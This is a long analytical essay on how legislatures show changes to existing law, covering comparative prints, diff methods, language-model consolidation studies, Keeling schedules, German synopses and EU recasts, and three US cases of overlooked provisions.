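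Neither percentage measures how often a finished print is wrong. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz call the first accuracy in parsing, but it seems to count instructions that the software could translate, whether or not the translation was right. Similarly, a completed edit is one that the software carried out, but an expert might have produced different text. The House appears to have published no error rate for the suite. In June 2020 the Clerk of the House said the language software had "a high degree of accuracy" when the relevant law was in the database, but gave no figure. The Clerk's reports from October 2020, December 2025 and July 2026 don't give one either.

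That gap is significant. A wrong edit is more dangerous than a failed one because it looks just like a correct edit, whereas a failed edit produces a notice. The House checks the text of bills more strictly. At a 2024 hearing, Acting Clerk Kevin McCumber said four enrolling clerks read each bill passed by both chambers "character by character" before it goes for signature (Committee on House Administration, *Oversight of Office of the Clerk*, 2024). They are checking that the final copy matches what Congress passed, so their work doesn't show whether an earlier comparative print was right.

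### Speed, access and the rest of the bill

The suite grew out of clause 12 of House Rule XXI, the floor-stage requirement that the House adopted in 2017. Two contractors adapted existing tools by the deadline at the end of that year, at a cost of $274,435. One of them won a further contract in August 2018 to build the current system, and by June 2020 the House had spent nearly $1.4 million on it. Work continued after the House repealed clause 12, and the Clerk announced the suite's release to all House offices on October 26, 2022.

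During the 2020 pilot, a House committee counsel who had just spent about 45 minutes preparing a print by hand ran the same job through the software. "The program did it in 10 seconds", the counsel told the Clerk of the House. This is one person's account of one print, and it leaves out any time spent checking the result. Still, a saving of that size could let staff make a print after every change to a draft, when they might otherwise wait until the bill is nearly finished.

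In the same report, the Clerk warned that changes to current law do not give the reader "a full understanding of the underlying proposal", and that free-standing provisions are "as important as the provisions amending current law". The second section of the wells bill, on closing wells without notice, has no words such as "is amended" for the software to recognize, so the software would not even produce a failure notice. To show such provisions, the team added a Bill Viewer, which displays the whole bill with an outline. A careful reader would find the second section there, but would still have to realize that it suspends the notice requirement in section 4.

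According to the Clerk of the House's most recent report, *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), dated July 17, all House staff can use the Bill Viewer and compare two versions of a bill. The tool that shows changes to current law is in an advanced edition, which requires an online course. More than 400 House staff have access to that edition, little changed from the 474 given in the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2025) in December. Selected staff at the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office can also use the suite. The Clerk's next report is due by December 18.

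The Senate began a pilot in 2025. By June 24, 2026, 30 support staff and more than 70 staff from senators', committee and leadership offices had access to the advanced edition. The number of office staff with access had been 60 the previous November. Surveys and focus groups found a strong desire to extend access to most or all of the Senate.

The public still cannot run its own comparisons. The American Governance Institute, an outside group, asked for the project to be made publicly available in its *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026).

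### Comparing two complete texts

Many comparison programs look for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. They treat those words as unchanged and mark the remaining words in the old text as deletions and those in the new text as insertions.

To find the sequence, a program can begin with very short pieces of the two texts and work up. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common sequence in the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. If i or j is zero, then L(i, j) is zero. Otherwise the program compares word i of the old text with word j of the new text:

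- If they match, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

The program fills in a table of these values, then traces back through it to recover the words themselves. For section 4 of the Public Wells Act, it would match every word except the "and" that became "or", and the display would show the change clearly.

The method works much less well when a drafter moves text. For example, a statute might list what a county must do after a well fails a test, and a new version might move the last duty to the top of the list.

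> Old: (1) notice; (2) testing; (3) repair.
>
> New: (1) repair; (2) notice; (3) testing.

Leaving punctuation aside, each list has six items, counting the numbers. The longest sequence common to both has only three. A program might keep the three numbers and mark all the words:

> (1) ~~notice~~ *repair*; (2) ~~testing~~ *notice*; (3) ~~repair~~ *testing*.

The county's duties are the same as before, but they all appear to have changed, mostly because of the numbering. Without the numbers, the program would keep "notice" and "testing" and mark only the move of "repair". The old and new texts also share other sequences of length three, such as "(1)", "notice" and "testing", so two programs could mark the same revision differently.

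Now suppose that the drafter also replaced "testing" with "advice". The display would be:

> (1) ~~notice~~ *repair*; (2) ~~testing~~ *notice*; (3) ~~repair~~ *advice*.

It has the same number of marks as before, but the county no longer has to test the well. A reader used to dismissing such marks as renumbering could easily miss the change.

Programs can use a document's structure to reduce the noise in a comparison. In the House's bill-to-bill tool, readers can use an outline to find each change, such as a renumbering, a new heading or a moved section. The tool also colors whole inserted or deleted blocks differently from edits within a sentence.

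Rewritten text causes a different problem, which also affects comparative prints of existing law. A bill may amend a section "to read as follows" and then set out the whole section again. The House software strikes the old text and inserts the new, so the print can mark the entire section as changed even if only one word is different. A text comparison of the two versions would isolate that word. But if the drafter has rephrased the section, the comparison may match little more than scattered words like "the" and "of", and reading the two versions side by side would be easier.

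Comparing words also cannot separate changes of substance from changes of phrasing. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about Thai law, includes 759 items that cite sections amended after the applicable version of the law. Researchers labeled each item by hand and found that the amendment had changed the rule needed to answer the question in 428 items and only the wording in the other 331. Giving models the current text instead of the older text lowered their scores in the first group and had no effect in the second. The items are test questions, not a sample of amendments, but a redline would have marked the text in both groups.

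### Language models

A language model can compare passages by meaning, which might help with rewritten text. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov et al., 2026) introduces a test for this because character-by-character tools miss paraphrases and shifts in meaning. *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison* (Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi, 2024) describes an earlier study at JPMorgan Chase that used GPT-4 to check whether contracts covered each point in the bank's templates. Reviewers judged 96% of its classifications correct, but they were not trained lawyers.

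Models can also carry out amendatory instructions, without anyone writing a grammar first. This capability is in demand outside the United States too. In France, government staff work each amendment into the official website's texts by hand, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023). The updated texts have no legal force, but lawyers treat them as the law and drafters start new amendments from them, so a mistake in one can spread to the next bill.

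Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard (2025), in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, tested two models on France's finance bill for 2024, which made 1,399 simple changes to 606 articles of law. GPT-4 could process 91% of the cases and got 61% of those right, or about 56% of the total. A smaller model they had trained for the task got slightly more of the cases it processed right, but could process only half of them all. They made their answer key by correcting GPT-4's output, which may have slightly favored GPT-4.

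The results were similar in Germany. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, had GPT-4.1-mini apply amendments to 908 provisions in four major codes. Half of the results matched the official text exactly, but only 21% did when the model had to apply several amendments in succession. Some of these errors came from extracting text from the government's PDFs rather than from the model's editing. The file format seems to matter a great deal, since Prior and colleagues cite an older rule-based system that reached 99% accuracy on well-structured Japanese statutes and another that reached only 37% on Greek PDFs.

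A legal expert then examined 100 of the German results that were not exact matches. In 36 the error materially changed the section, and in 12 it was more serious, in a category that covers changes to people's rights and confusions of "and" with "or". The model's output still scored 93% to 99% on standard measures of similarity. Such scores can be very misleading for law, since a version of section 4 of the Public Wells Act with the wrong conjunction would share about 98% of its words with the correct one.

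These models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date. A more lasting concern is that a model can make a mistake without any sign of it. The House software stops and issues a notice when it cannot find the words that a bill strikes, but a model asked for the amended section will usually produce something that reads well. *BLT* (2023), a set of basic tests of handling legal text, found that some models, when given an amended statute, returned the old wording, presumably from memory. Claude 2.1 did so in 17 of 1,000 trials, and a comparative print made from any of those answers would have shown no change.

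Prior and colleagues recommend treating every model-made text as a draft for people to verify. Ordinary text comparison could make checking easier. A program would mark every difference between the existing statute and the model's version, and a reviewer would match each mark to an instruction in the bill. Any mark or instruction left unmatched would point to a possible error, either a change the bill didn't call for or an amendment the model ignored.

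## Other ways legislatures show a change

A comparative print accompanies a bill but is not part of it, so Congress can enact a law whose print was wrong or missing. Many US state constitutions require the bill itself to write out every section it amends, and some state legislatures also mark the changes in the bill. Britain, Germany and the European Union use other displays, many of them advisory.

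### Setting out the section in full

The rule in the Washington State Legislature's *Article 2, Section 37* is typical. An amending act may not merely cite the title of the law it changes, and "the section amended shall be set forth at full length". Under such a rule, the first section of the wells bill, which only orders a change from "and" to "or", would be unconstitutional. The bill would have to reproduce all of section 4 as amended, and the last condition would read:

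> (2) a second test has confirmed the contamination or the residents have another source of drinking water.

A legislator reading a clean text could see that either fact would allow the Commissioner to close a well, but not that existing law requires both, because the text doesn't show which words are new.

States adopted these rules to stop "blind" amendments. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *People ex rel. Drake v. Mahaney* (1865), a lawyer named T. W. Lockwood said that before the state's 1850 constitution, bills cited a section by number and listed words to remove and insert, and legislators often did not know what they were voting for. In *Mayor of Boonville v. Trigg* (1870), the court complained that similar amendments in Missouri had made it almost impossible to work out what the legislature meant.

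The Michigan case concerned an act that set up a new police force for Detroit and abolished the office of city marshal. The city's charter provided for a marshal, but the act did not reprint any of the charter, and the defendant argued that this made it an unconstitutional amendment. Justice Thomas Cooley, writing for the court, agreed that the constitution targeted a real abuse. Legislatures had passed amendments "in terms so blind" that they deceived some members, and the public could not easily make the comparison needed to find out what had changed. Cooley thought some drafters had perhaps written amendments this way in order to deceive.

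But the police act was complete in itself, and anyone who read it would learn that the marshal's office was to end, so Cooley upheld it. He reasoned that if every new act had to reprint each older law it changed by implication, the statutes would grow until, "from mere immensity of material", nobody could tell what the law was.

Ten years later, in *Mok v. Detroit Building & Savings Ass'n No. 4*, Cooley found that an act did not qualify for this exception. The 1869 act let people form building and savings associations under an 1855 act on companies that built and leased houses. The 1855 act referred them to an 1853 act on mining and manufacturing companies. The 1869 act also changed several of the 1853 requirements without reprinting them, which left people "to fit the new act to the old as best they may". It was unclear whether the associations owed the taxes that mining companies paid,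 or whether their directors could be punished for failing to file an annual report. The court held the whole 1869 act invalid.

A reader could understand the police act on its own, but needed two other statutes to understand the 1869 act. In *People v. Stimer*, a 1929 case about the state's commissioner of agriculture, the court similarly asked whether an act defined the commissioner's powers "without resort to or dependence on any other statute". This test protects readers from unintelligible acts, but does less for readers who understand a new act and don't know which older rule it displaces.

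The second section of the wells bill, which lets the Commissioner close wells without notice until 2030, is a borderline case. It is as easy to understand as the police act, but Yuille (2023), in *Constitutional Requirements for Bills and Laws*, a guide from the Michigan House Fiscal Agency, warns that an exception in one act to the provisions of another could count as a forbidden amendment by reference. If a court took that view, the legislature would have to reprint section 4 with the exception written in. The Ramseyer rule would never require this because it covers only specific amendments. Michigan's rule can therefore cover some changes that a comparative print omits, although the exception for complete acts gives drafters a lot of latitude to avoid reprinting.

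Courts enforce the state rules, and a legislature cannot waive them by majority vote. The drawback is that a court may strike down an act years after people have started to rely on it. Some states have softened their rules to avoid this. The Kansas constitution calls for a liberal construction "to effectuate the acts of the legislature" (50 Constitutions, *Subject and title of bills; amendment or revival of statutes*). In *Hall v. Ragland* (1982), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that an amending act could not merely substitute words, but did not have to be so complete that nobody would need to consult anything else.

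Reprinting also creates a problem that editing instructions avoid. Suppose one bill changes "and" to "or" in section 4 and another extends the notice period in the same section from 30 days to 60. If both drafters worked from existing law, the second bill has to reprint the section with the old "and". If it passes a week after the first, it seems to reverse a change its sponsor may not have known about. The court in *Gordon v. People*, an 1880 Michigan case, thought it would be dangerous to let the "merely nominal" re-enactment of unchanged words disturb statutes passed in the meantime. According to 50 Constitutions' *Mode of revision and amendment*, a 1976 provision in Oregon's constitution gives effect to both acts as far as their purposes allow, and if they conflict, the one the governor signed last controls.

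### Marking the changes in the bill

Some states show the full text with the changes marked in it. Washington's legislative rules require drafters to underline new words and to strike through deleted words and put them in double parentheses. New York's bills put deletions in brackets. A Washington legislator reading the wells bill would see the struck "and" next to the underlined "or" in the document that the legislature votes on.

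Marking changes to existing law in the bill itself avoids a weakness of the Ramseyer rule. When a legislature amends and reprints a bill, the new version marks its own changes to existing law. A US House committee's comparative print does not change, even if the House rewrites the bill before voting. Free-standing provisions are also visible because they are part of the bill, and Washington labels each one "NEW SECTION". The label shows that the provision edits no existing section, but not which existing sections it affects.

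The main drawback is length. Under Washington's rules, a large federal bill would have to contain the full text of every section it amended. Members might find its substance harder to locate, even though no change was hidden.

### Keeling schedules

British bills usually amend Acts through instructions, as federal bills do in the United States. A Keeling schedule shows how an Act would read if a bill's changes were made. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the name comes from Edward Keeling, a member of Parliament who asked for such a document in 1938.

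The formal version of the schedule is part of the bill, and Parliament enacts it. The UK Parliament's *HL Deb 21 October 1969 vol 304 c1691* (1969) records the Lord Chancellor proposing such a schedule for a bill that changed the law on business tenancies. The schedule would set out nine sections of a 1954 Act, one subsection of a tenth section, and one of that Act's schedules, "as amended by this Part of this Act". Landlords and tenants could then read the new law in one place without applying the edits themselves.

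Formal schedules are rare. They work only when a bill changes the older Act entirely through textual amendments and repeals, and someone has to correct the schedule if members later amend one of the bill's clauses. A simpler way to get much of the benefit is to put the final form of the amended section into the bill itself. In the UK Parliament's *HL Deb 02 February 1999 vol 596 cc1421-3* (1999), a peer proposed a Keeling schedule for one section of the Trustee Act 1925, with the Law Society's support. The minister had offered that morning to use the simpler method instead.

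Today the name usually refers to a redline that a government department publishes separately. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* schedules, for example, strike through deletions, italicize additions and carry a warning not to treat the document as "a definitive statement of the law". The department decides when to publish. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) page is dated April 1, 2025, five weeks after the government introduced the bill. When a data protection bill was before Parliament in 2023, Conventus Law carried redlines of three existing laws and noted that the government might produce its own "in due course".

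The title is also a poor guide to the base text. UK Parliament lists a "Keeling text" from June 28, 2022, that shows how government amendments would change the Procurement Bill. It compares one version of the bill with another and does not show how the bill would change existing law.

### Old and new law in columns

In Germany, the equivalent document is a *Synopse*, which puts existing law on the left and the proposed law on the right. In *Gesetzgebung transparenter machen* (2021), the liberal FDP, then in opposition, called for a synopsis with highlighted changes to accompany every government bill and every earlier draft. The party entered government later that year, and the new coalition promised synopses for bills that amend existing law.

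The resulting rule took effect on June 1, 2024. The Bundesregierung's *Änderung der Gemeinsamen Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien* (2024), a federal government decision changing the ministries' rules of procedure, provides that an amending bill "should" (*soll*) have a synopsis. After the cabinet approves the bill, the ministry in charge sends the synopsis to the relevant committees of both chambers. The cabinet does not approve the synopsis itself, to avoid doubt about which text is official.

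The rule also covers drafts that ministries circulate to other ministries, state governments and interest groups, so people can see the changes while the government is still deciding what to propose. In this respect it is broader than the Ramseyer rule. If a draft is very urgent or very long, the ministry may supply the synopsis later, but must have it ready for committee deliberations in the Bundestag, the elected chamber. That seems a better compromise than the Senate's Cordon rule, which lets a committee skip the print to save time.

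The German government expects that software will eventually produce synopses at the push of a button. But in October 2024, the Bundesregierung's *Eckpunkte zur einheitlichen Nutzung der E-Gesetzgebung* (2024) reported that ministries still used many different programs to take a law from first draft to publication.

Columns make each version easy to read as continuous text, and they leave room for provisions that have no predecessor. A *Synopse* (2023) for a bill on consumer lawsuits prints an entire new Act in the right-hand column, with nothing opposite it. A comparative print under the Ramseyer rule would have omitted the Act. But a reader could wrongly conclude from the blank space that everything in the Act was new. Its first section provides for two kinds of lawsuit, and German law had allowed one of them since 2018, under the code of civil procedure.

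Column displays can also omit context to save space. The Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, a 197-page comparison of current and proposed law, replaces unchanged items with an ellipsis. Its first entry, a list of people whom an authority may not question as witnesses, shows the third item in full but not the first two. John Bell Williams objected to a similar omission in the US House in 1966.

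Negotiators need more columns because they have to track several proposals at once. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. Their staff usually work from a four-column document that contains the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise so far. Negotiators can see who has conceded on each phrase. But the base text is the Commission's proposal, so if that proposal consists of edits to an existing law, all four columns may contain only competing edits.

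The German *Synopse zum Entwurf BLF-Begleitgesetz* (2017), on a bill about financial transfers between the federal government and the states, avoids this problem. Its first column gives existing law. The other three give the government's bill, the changes requested by the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments), and the changes made or sought during the parliamentary process. A reader can follow one provision from current law to the latest draft on a single page. However, someone has to keep all four columns up to date, and long provisions are hard to read in narrow columns.

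### When the whole law is rewritten

All of these displays work best when most of the old text remains. A rewrite that reorders and renumbers a law can fill a redline with marks that have little to do with substance. It may also put the old and new versions of a provision many pages apart in a column display.

The EU has a procedure that limits this problem by separating changes from text carried over unchanged. It first tried codification, which merges an act and its later amendments into a single new act without changing their substance. Progress was slow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)645* (2001) counted 27 codified texts since a 1994 agreement to speed up the work, out of about 2,400 families of legislation. Codification also could not help when an act needed a substantive change.

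In the EU, a recast is a new act that combines substantive amendments with the unchanged provisions of an earlier act and repeals that earlier act, as EU Monitor's *Codification of Legislation* explains. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Acuerdo Interinstitucional de 28 de noviembre de 2001* (2002), the Spanish text of the agreement that set up the technique, traces it to a 1992 call by EU leaders for legislation that is more accessible and easier to understand.

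Under the agreement, the Commission's proposal must clearly identify the substantive changes. Lawyers from all three institutions then check that the passages presented as unchanged are in fact unchanged. The institutions need this check because Parliament normally confines its amendments to the parts marked as changed, so a hidden change elsewhere could escape debate. Such a check is unusual, as Speakers of the US House declined to verify comparative prints word by word, and the UK and German governments supply their displays without any guarantee. The procedure takes expert time, and the final act omits the markings.

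The problem is more extreme when the US Congress codifies federal law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the United States Code, drafts bills that repeal scattered statutes on a subject and re-enact them as a new, reorganized title of the Code. These bills restate the law and should not change its policy. A comparative print would show every old statute struck out and the entire new title inserted, so nearly every word would be marked.

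Codification bills therefore come with a disposition table, which lists each old provision and gives either its new location or the reason it has none. Notes on the new sections identify their sources. If a legislature moved the Public Wells Act into a new Water Code, part of the table might look like this.

| Public Wells Act | Water Code |
|---|---|
| Section 4(a), closing a well after a failed test | Section 1204(a) |
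| Section 4(b)(1), 30 days' notice to the county | Section 1210(c) |
| Section 4(b)(2), second test and another source of water | Section 1204(b) |
| Section 9, report due in 1988 | Repealed as obsolete |

A reader can check that every old provision has a row. If the notice requirement had none, the drafter would have to explain where it went. The source notes allow the opposite check, since a new section without a source may be new law. But the table gives only locations, so it would look the same if the drafter replaced "and" with "or" while moving the conditions to section 1204(b). A careful reader would use the table to find the matching passages and then compare them word by word.

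EU recasts usually end with a similar "correlation table". *Annex C*, a related table published with one UK Act, lists each section alongside its clause number at successive stages of the bill in the Commons and the Lords. This helps readers find earlier debates about a section but does not show whether its wording changed.

### The devices compared

In this table, "binding" means that the displayed text is, or will become, part of the law.

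| Device | Legally binding or advisory | Base text | Do free-standing provisions appear? | Does it survive a full rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative print | Advisory, though chamber rules require it | Existing law | No | Poorly; nearly everything has a mark |
| Full-text re-enactment | Binding | None; only the new text appears | Yes, elsewhere in the bill | The new text is readable, but the changes don't show |
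| Marked text in the bill | Binding text with advisory markings | Existing law | Yes, but not next to the law they affect | Poorly |
| Formal Keeling schedule | Binding | Existing Act | No | No; it depends on textual amendments |
| Departmental Keeling schedule | Advisory | Usually the existing Act, sometimes the bill | No | Poorly |
| German synopsis | Advisory | Existing law | Yes, next to a blank column | Partly; moved text may lose its match |
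| EU four-column document | Advisory | Commission's proposal | Yes | Partly, but it may not show existing law |
| EU recast | Binding once adopted; markings appear only in the proposal | Earlier act | Yes, if they are in the recast act | Partly, with help from a correlation table |
| Disposition table | Advisory | Old law, listed by provision | No; source notes can reveal them | Yes for location, no for wording |

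## Whether legislators catch consequential edits

The devices described so far all rely on legislators to recognize which of the edits they see matter. A direct test would give some staff a comparative print and others only the bill, then count the consequential edits each group found. The House's rollout of its Comparative Print Suite isn't such a test, because staff choose whether to take the course that gives them access to the comparison with current law, and those who take it may already read bills more carefully than their colleagues.

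Comparing how many edits members missed before and after the House strengthened the Ramseyer rule in the 2010s would also be hard to interpret. By then, Rules Committee prints were routinely replacing committees' texts on the floor. The Congressional Research Service examined 82 of these prints and found that 44 changed a committee's bill. If members missed as many edits after the rule change as before, the improved comparative prints might have failed, or they might have described texts that the House no longer voted on.

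In three unusually well-documented cases, Congress passed a provision that many members later said they had not known about or had not understood, and members argued in public about who knew what and when. All three provisions entered the text while the House and Senate were settling a final version in conference, when neither chamber's rules required a comparative print.

### Interim US attorneys, 2006

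The President appoints each district's chief federal prosecutor, called a US attorney, with the Senate's consent. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 110-58* (2007), a 1986 law let the Attorney General fill a vacancy for up to 120 days, after which the district court could choose someone to serve until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Section 502 of the 2006 act renewing the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law, replaced two subsections of the law on vacancies with one. In simplified wording, a comparative print would have looked like this.

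> ~~(c) An interim US attorney may serve until the earlier of (1) the date a presidential appointee takes over, or (2) 120 days after the Attorney General's appointment.~~
>
> ~~(d) If the 120 days run out, the district court may appoint someone to serve until the vacancy is filled.~~
>
> *(c) An interim US attorney may serve until a presidential appointee takes over.*

The time limit had given the administration a reason to send the Senate a nominee. Without it, the Attorney General's choice could serve indefinitely and the Senate might never vote. Most senators would probably have understood this from the marked text, since the struck-out words gave their own chamber a check on the executive. The only official explanation was a sentence in the conference managers' statement, where they described section 502 as new and said that it "addresses an inconsistency in the appointment process of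 United States Attorneys".

Senators had ample time to examine the provision. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee when the bill passed, told the Senate in *The PATRIOT Act* (2005) that the conferees had agreed on their text on December 8. The bill became law on March 9, 2006. At a hearing the next year, published as the committee's *Preserving Prosecutorial Independence* (2007), Charles Schumer of New York said that someone had slipped the provision in "in the dead of night". Specter replied that the text had been open to examination for about three months. But he also said he had learned of the change only a few weeks before the hearing, when Dianne Feinstein of California mentioned it on the Senate floor.

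Specter's chief counsel traced the change to a request from the Justice Department. The department wanted it because a court in South Dakota had appointed someone who did not meet the legal requirements, and because some judges doubted that courts should make these appointments at all. Senators became interested in the provision only after the department asked at least seven US attorneys to resign on December 7, 2006. If the department had used its new power sparingly, the edit might have stayed obscure for years.

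At least one Senate office caught the edit but could not stop it, if Patrick Leahy of Vermont remembered correctly. In a debate on repairing the law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous-Consent Request--S. 214* (2007), Leahy told the Senate that he had objected through his staff at the time, "but to no avail", and that the conference had excluded Democratic members. Feinstein then said the provision had gone in "unbeknownst to any of us". A marked text in the conference report might have helped Leahy's office as much as those that missed the change, because his staff could have shown other senators exactly what they were about to lose.

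Congress restored the time limit and the court's role in the *Preserving United States Attorney Independence Act of 2007*. The House committee's report on its own version of the bill did include a section on changes in existing law, as the Ramseyer rule requires. But restoring the old words did not settle how much they protected the Senate's role in confirming U.S. attorneys. Halstead (2007), in *Restoring Checks and Balances in the Confirmation Process of U.S. Attorneys*, had told the House that Attorneys General sometimes made successive interim appointments, including four in a row for one person. In November 2025, Roll Call's *High profile cases to test wording of US attorney law from 2007* (2025) reported that the restored section was about to be tested in court.

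### Sound recordings, 1999

The copyright amendment of 1999 is a harder case for comparative prints, because the people handling the bill did see the new words. The *Satellite Home Viewer Improvement Act of 1999* added "as a sound recording" to the Copyright Act's definition of a work made for hire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, the addition appeared under the heading "Technical Amendments". The relevant part of a print would have looked like this.

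> (2) a work specially ordered or commissioned for use … as a part of a motion picture or other audiovisual work, *as a sound recording,* as a translation …

Marybeth Peters, who headed the US Copyright Office, explained the amendment's effect to a House subcommittee in May 2000 (Peters, 2000, *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire*). The law treats the company that commissions a work as its author only if the work belongs to a category on the list and both sides agree in writing. Otherwise the people who created the work are its authors. Section 203 of the Act lets authors cancel a transfer of their rights after 35 years and make a better deal, but not for works made for hire. Recording contracts almost always described the recordings as works made for hire. Before the amendment, that description had no legal force for a commissioned recording unless the recording fitted another category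 on the list. Afterwards it would have force in every such contract, and the musicians could not reclaim their recordings.

A comparative print would have marked four words in a definition and shown section 203 unmarked or not at all, since the bill did not amend it. A reader who looked up section 203 would still have needed to know that musicians and record companies disagreed about the old law. The companies argued that a track on an album was already on the list as a contribution to a collective work. Peters thought this might well be right for albums, but noted that the argument could weaken if people began to download songs one at a time.

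Howard Coble of North Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, was angry at suggestions that the amendment had been inserted secretly. The House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000) records him saying at the hearing that two staffers raised the amendment a few days before the conference ended, that the whole conference staff discussed it openly, and that no member or staffer objected. They had also consulted the Register, and Howard Berman of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled her confirming that both companies and artists customarily registered recordings as works made for hire. That made the amendment look like a clarification of existing practice.

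Yet Peters told the same hearing that the change was substantive. The most likely explanation is that the staff had asked her about practice and drawn their own conclusion about the law. Her office registered recordings without checking whether they met the legal test, so the registrations were weak evidence that they did. The staff misunderstood a four-word change even though the leading expert had answered their question correctly.

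The warning came from people who stood to lose from the amendment. On November 17, 1999, a Los Angeles law firm wrote to California's two senators to object to it. The next day, while the House was debating the final bill, an official of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, phoned Berman and faxed him the letter. Half an hour later the House adopted the conference report. Congress reversed the amendment in 2000, long before 2013, the first year musicians could have used section 203.

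Berman told the subcommittee that an amendment is not technical if it adopts one of two reasonable but opposing views, held by different groups, of what the law means. Reviewers cannot apply this test from a redline alone, because the disagreement is not in the text. Not everyone at the hearing accepted that Congress had made a mistake. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia, who had helped negotiate the bill, still regarded the amendment as a clarification, and Peters thought that it had "much merit" as policy, although she wanted to exempt the main performers. Congress seems to have misjudged this edit rather than overlooked it.

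### Access to tax returns, 2004

In November 2004, Congress combined nine spending bills into one package of more than 3,000 pages. Section 222 of one part required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give agents of the two Appropriations Committee chairmen access to its "facilities and any tax returns or return information contained therein", "notwithstanding any other provision of law" on the disclosure of returns. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential and punishes unauthorized disclosure with up to five years in jail, but the new section bypassed those penalties. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley, Baucus Assert Finance Committee Jurisdiction to Appropriators* (2004) prints the whole section and warns that the chairmen's agents could have read any return and passed on what they found.

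Section 222 was a free-standing provision, so a comparative print of the bill would not have shown it. A redline against an earlier draft would have marked it as new text, along with everything else negotiators had added to the package. But its meaning was plain to anyone who read page 1,112, unlike the effect of the US attorney amendment, which was easy to miss without the old text alongside.

The IRS itself drafted section 222. In *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill*, a letter to Senator Kent Conrad of North Dakota, the agency's commissioner says that House Appropriations staff had asked for the access to IRS processing facilities that the tax committees' staff already had (Everson, 2004). IRS legislative staff hurriedly adapted an existing provision and did not notice that they had left out its safeguards. They expected the House's professional drafters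 to correct the language or someone else to vet it. Senior appropriators relied on their own staff. Ted Stevens of Alaska, chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Senate that aides from both parties had been present when his staff read the bill through. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, had urged colleagues that same day to vote for the package. Both said they had not known section 222 was in it (Congressional Record, 2004).

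Staff outside the Appropriations Committee found the provision on Saturday, November 20, hours before the Senate was due to vote. In *Tax Return Privacy*, Conrad credited his own aides, and one in particular, who had come in that day and read through more than 3,646 pages of bill and explanation. The Senate Finance Committee's *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues* (2004) says that aides to its chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, found the section that morning. The Los Angeles Times' *'Honest Mistakes' or 'Beyond the Pale'?* names Conrad's aide as the first to point out the implications. The two offices may have found it independently. Neither credited a redline or any other comparison, so although the case is good evidence that careful readers can catch a dangerous provision, it doesn't show that comparison displays help them.

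Removing the section was harder than finding it because the House had already gone home and Stevens at first objected to deleting the language, promising instead that the chairmen would never use it. The Senate then passed a resolution nullifying the section, and the U.S. Senate's *H. Con. Res. 528* (2004) directed that the section be removed from the final copy of the bill. The House agreed on December 6 by 381 votes to 0, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.528*.

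Grassley and Max Baucus of Montana, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, did not accept that haste explained everything. They obtained messages that appropriations staff had exchanged on November 18, and alleged that the staff knew the provision belonged in the tax code and had "revised it to conceal" it from the tax committees. The allegation deserves some caution, because Everson's account points to carelessness and the two senators were defending their committee's territory. If the allegation is right, somebody avoided drafting the provision as an amendment to the tax code because that would have alerted the readers most likely to object.

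### How members learn what a bill contains

No senior member in these cases described finding the provision by reading the bill. Specter heard about the US attorney amendment from a colleague and asked a committee staff lawyer to investigate. Berman got a phone call and a fax. Conrad's aides read the spending bill. Byrd said that senators had to depend on staff who were "dead, as it were, with fatigue". This dependence is probably unavoidable in a legislature that handles thousands of pages, so a display has to work for a tired aide with expertise in one subject, and someone then has to persuade a member to act.

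Research on Congress describes a similar division of labor. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 congressional counsels from both parties and both chambers. Many saw policy as their own job and exact wording as the job of the chambers' professional drafting offices. They also stressed that members and their advisers rely heavily on explanatory material such as committee reports. Under this arrangement, the drafters of a change like the copyright amendment can get the wording right without knowing whom it will harm, while the policy staff may never study the wording.

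*Legislating in the Dark* (Curry 2015) draws on interviews and Curry's time working in Congress to study how House leaders control information. Ordinary members lack the time and staff to examine most bills, so they take cues from party leaders and committee chairs. Leaders can increase that dependence by releasing a bill's text shortly before a vote or by writing it in complicated language. If Curry is right, the timing of a display of changes may matter as much as its accuracy, and the people who control the timing won't always want members to read closely. His argument doesn't explain the US attorney amendment well, because senators had three months to study it.

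Neither work measured how often readers catch consequential edits. A counsel who accurately reports that members rely on summaries may not know how many important changes the summaries leave out, and nobody can report an edit they never learned about.

### Catches that leave no record

The three cases became famous because of what followed: the Justice Department dismissed prosecutors, musicians with good lawyers protested, and senators discovered that strangers could have read everyone's tax returns. All three provisions also threatened people who could make Congress listen, including the Senate itself. An edit that slightly harmed a million people with no lobbyist could easily have stayed in the law without becoming widely known.

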